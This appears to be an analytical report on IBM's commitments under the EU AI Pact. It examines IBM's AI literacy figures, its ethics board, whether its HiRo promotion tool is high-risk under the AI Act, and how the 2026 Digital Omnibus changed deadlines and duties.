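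The AI Office surveyed the Pact's signatories about how they teach people about AI, and began publishing the answers in February 2025. The April edition, the European Commission's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025), has 28 entries. IBM's is one of 14 under the heading "fully implemented". The companies supplied the information. The European Commission's *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025), the web page for the collection, states that publication does not imply endorsement or evaluation.

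IBM encourages its employees to complete at least 40 hours of learning a year, and they complete 80 on average. Its learning platform tracks each person's hours and offers AI courses ranging from fundamentals and ethics to data science. The platform suggests courses, but employees choose their own. About 60% of staff also took part in the "watsonx challenge", in which they used IBM's AI products to devise solutions for their own work. The entry also describes training for clients, which Leclerc had promised. IBM adapts this training to the products they use, but doesn't give the number of clients it has trained.

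These figures do not measure AI literacy. The 80 hours cover learning of every kind, so an employee could reach the average with courses on sales or project management. Even a count of hours spent on AI courses would show only how long people had studied, and an average can hide large differences between employees. The watsonx challenge concerned AI, but a person can build a useful assistant without learning when to distrust its output. IBM writes that its efforts have improved employees' understanding of AI, but it cites no test or survey. It also gives no figures from before the pledge, so readers cannot tell from its reporting whether anything changed after it signed.

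IBM's entry leaves out the required annual training in AI ethics, which may be its best evidence. A completion rate for that training would have been more informative than the 80 hours, but IBM did not give one in its account of the ethics board either.

Mural, which makes a digital whiteboard, did give such a figure. It introduced a mandatory AI course for all staff in 2024, and 93% completed it. It also reported that 85% of its AI team attended a live session on the AI Act's main provisions, bans and high-risk categories. These figures show how many people took the training, but not what they learned. IBM has a far wider range of jobs, and courses that employees choose for their own roles may teach some of them more than a single general course would. The Commission doesn't seem to have checked the entries closely, since it listed Mural under "fully implemented" although Mural described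 its programme as partially rolled out.

### Governance before and after the pledge

Most of what IBM has published about its AI governance describes arrangements that existed before it signed the Pact. In 2022 a personnel team already had to satisfy internal ethics reviewers before it could use a new AI tool. In December 2023 IBM (2023) publicised a case study of its ethics board by the research firm Gartner. The board makes the results of its reviews available to all employees. According to IBM, a project office under the chief privacy officer supports the board and helps set its agenda.

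IBM's Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology is responsible for much of the compliance work. In the IBM case study *Building trust in AI*, Lee Cox, a vice president in that office, calls the company's work on the GDPR "probably the closest analog" to what AI regulation requires. IBM was already citing the case study in November 2024, so it is very unlikely to describe a response to the Pact.

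IBM has since renamed the ethics board the Responsible Technology Board, and Betsy Greytok has replaced Christina Montgomery as co-chair alongside Francesca Rossi. IBM now describes the board's work as covering emerging technologies such as quantum computing, though the board's earlier mission already included "other technologies". The company also presents its principles in a new framework, which adds environmental sustainability and the wellbeing of society as considerations. IBM applies it through the same governance programme and software as before.

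IBM does not attribute any of these changes to the Pact. Its article on the board's first five years mentions the Pact alongside the Seoul AI Business Pledge and the Rome Call for AI Ethics, as voluntary commitments that add to a "complex landscape" of rules. IBM appears to treat the Pact as one more set of expectations for its existing programme to meet. That is probably enough to keep the governance pledge, which doesn't require a new strategy, but it does not suggest that signing changed how IBM governs AI.

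### Mapping high-risk systems

In its literacy entry, IBM told the AI Office that whether a system is high-risk "depends on each specific use-case of our clients". This is largely correct for general-purpose tools, because the AI Act classifies most systems by their intended purpose. But under the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider specifies that purpose, in its advertising as well as its technical documents. If IBM marketed an assistant for screening job applicants, IBM itself would have set the purpose.

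The answer also leaves out the systems IBM uses internally. Some other signatories were more specific. OpenSky Data Systems, an Irish company, had concluded that none of the systems it deployed was high-risk. Mural had built an inventory with a standard card for each AI system it developed, and the Italian telecoms company Fastweb had listed its systems and analysed their risks. The survey was about literacy, so IBM may well have an internal map that it had no reason to mention. It does not appear to have published one, and the pledge doesn't require it to.

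### An example from IBM's personnel department

*Creating the future of human resources* (Spencer, June 2022), an IBM case study, describes HiRo, an AI tool that helps with promotions. IBM's personnel staff used to collect data on thousands of employees from several systems and put it into spreadsheets with about 75 columns. HiRo gathers the data, then shows managers whether each employee meets the promotion criteria and what steps are still needed. People decide on nominations and pay. In a pilot at IBM's consulting business in North America, HiRo cut the quarterly process from ten weeks to about five, and IBM planned to extend it worldwide. Fortune (2023) described IBM's use of AI in stronger terms, as "automating the determination" of who qualifies for a raise or promotion.

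IBM is both provider and deployer if it uses HiRo for employees in the EU and HiRo counts as an AI system under the Act. Such a system has to infer how to produce its output, so a program that only applies fixed rules written by people might not qualify. IBM calls HiRo "ethical AI", which makes it reasonable to assume that HiRo qualifies.

One of Annex III's two employment categories covers recruitment. The other includes systems intended for decisions on promotion or dismissal, or for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance. HiRo seems to belong in the second, and leaving the decisions to managers does not exclude it. The European Commission issued guidance on this in May 2026 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026), a tool may be high-risk if it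 materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes the final choice. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding but that national authorities are expected to follow them.

Article 6(3) then allows four exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk:

- **A narrow procedural task.** Collecting and formatting employees' data could qualify, but HiRo also compares employees with the promotion criteria.
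- **Improving work that a human has already completed.** This does not fit, because HiRo does its work before managers decide.
- **Detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them.** HiRo has a different purpose.
- **Preparing for a human assessment.** This is IBM's best argument, since managers and personnel staff use HiRo's output to reach their own decisions.

However, none of these exceptions helps IBM if HiRo profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's performance at work. On IBM's own description, HiRo compares employees' experience and performance with set criteria. That looks like profiling, so HiRo is probably high-risk. IBM could reply that HiRo merely checks recorded facts, such as time in a grade, and leaves the evaluation to managers, but that argument would be more reasonable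 for a simpler tool. Either way, HiRo belongs on the map IBM pledged to make, which covers all systems in high-risk areas.

IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI* describes another personnel tool, AskHR, which answers questions about payslips and sick leave and submits holiday requests. Those tasks fall outside the employment category. AskHR also helps managers process pay changes, which comes closer to that category, but carrying out a decision a manager has already made is probably a narrow procedural task.

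### The Commission's one-year review

On 15 December 2025 the European Commission reported that all signatories had "initiated internal processes" to meet the three core commitments. By then the Pact had more than 230 signatories, and the AI Office had received 105 reports. The companies that hadn't reported had not necessarily broken their pledges, because those that joined later were not yet due to report. If all 105 reports came from the first signatories, about nine in ten of that group had reported, but the Commission did not give a breakdown.

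The reports alone cannot support a claim about all signatories, since more than half had not submitted one. The Commission may have had other information, but it did not say what. The claim is also modest, because a company that had held a first meeting about mapping its systems could say it had initiated a process. The Commission did not report how many companies had finished their maps or how many high-risk systems they had found. It gave more detail on literacy, describing awareness campaigns, tailored training and practical guidelines.

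The 105 reports describe what many companies said they had done and what they had found difficult. The companies asked for standards and guidance to arrive on time, and struggled to understand how the AI Act interacts with other laws. Signatories also told the Commission about the cost of compliance, and it used their feedback in its proposal to simplify the Act. Companies therefore had some reason to emphasise both their progress and the burden. The reports also cannot show how much of the progress was due to the Pact, because they include no comparison with companies that had not signed.

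Daily Jus' *AI Pact Marks First Anniversary* (2026) called the reports "detailed", but the Commission did not name the companies that reported and does not appear to have published any of the reports. IBM does not appear to have published one either. It was among the first signatories and answered the literacy survey, so it probably submitted a report, but there is no public confirmation.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

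The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to apply. It gave companies 16 more months for Annex III systems, until 2 December 2027, and one more year for AI in regulated products, until 2 August 2028. In the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators attributed the extensions to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which they feared would raise the cost of compliance.

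The delay also enlarges an exemption for older systems. A system already in use in the EU before the high-risk duties take effect is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption can now cover a hiring tool launched in early 2027, which would have been too late under the original timetable. If IBM already uses HiRo in the EU and leaves its design unchanged, the high-risk duties might never apply to it, although such software rarely stays the same for long. The exemption is narrower for IBM's government clients, because high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out.

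Another amendment bears on IBM's argument that risk depends on the client. A client that turns a general-purpose IBM tool into a high-risk system becomes that system's provider, much as IBM wanted in 2021, but IBM must then help the client comply. The Omnibus states that this help can include supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing, and it adds fines for failing to cooperate. IBM can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its tool is not to be made into a high-risk system.

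The literacy duty has become easier to meet. The original wording required "a sufficient level" of AI literacy, whereas companies now need only take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing any particular level for any individual. The official text keeps this duty on companies and also gives the Commission and member states a duty to support them. Cooley summarised the change as a shift towards the second duty. IBM's figures on hours and participation could not demonstrate a sufficient level of literacy, but they are better evidence under the new wording because they show that IBM has taken measures.

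Most transparency duties kept their original date of 2 August 2026, but providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This would probably cover IBM assistants that run on its Granite models. Under the Pact, the AI Office could only receive IBM's report, but for such products it can now demand information, carry out inspections and impose fines.

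### Which pledges are now law

Because the pledges lapse as the corresponding parts of the Act apply, the new dates divide them into several groups.

| Pledge | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Adopt an AI governance strategy (core) | Voluntary; the Act does not require a company-wide AI strategy |
| Map systems in high-risk areas (core) | Voluntary; the rules on classification apply from December 2027 |
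| Promote AI literacy (core) | Law since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI; make generated content detectable; label deepfakes; label text on matters of public interest | Law since August 2026, with the later December date for marking by older systems |
| Give deployers the means to label content; tell people, as a deployer, that they are dealing with AI | Mostly voluntary; the Act has no general duty in these terms |
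| Manage risks; use high-quality data; build in logging; inform deployers; ensure human oversight; inform workers | Voluntary until December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products |
| Explain adverse decisions | Formally law since August 2026 for high-risk systems, but probably without effect before December 2027 |

The last row reflects an oddity in the drafting of the Omnibus, which postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and most of the duties attached to those systems, but not Article 86, the right to an explanation. That right covers only high-risk systems, so it is hard to see how anyone could rely on it before the definition applies.

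A legal duty has largely replaced IBM's literacy pledge. That duty does not cover clients, so IBM's promise to teach them remains voluntary, as do its governance and mapping pledges. The Pact provides for only one report, after which the first signatories' mapping pledge will run for about two years with no further duty to report on it.

IBM does not appear to have taken a public position on the delay, but its past statements suggest that it had reasons to support one. In 2021 it asked for more than 24 months to prepare, and the new dates give companies 40 months from the Act's entry into force for Annex III systems. IBM (2024) also wrote in its policy agenda that successful implementation would depend partly on guidelines from the authorities, and many of those guidelines arrived late. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called the delay "urgent" in February and wanted legislators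 to approve it separately from wider reforms, but this does not establish IBM's position.
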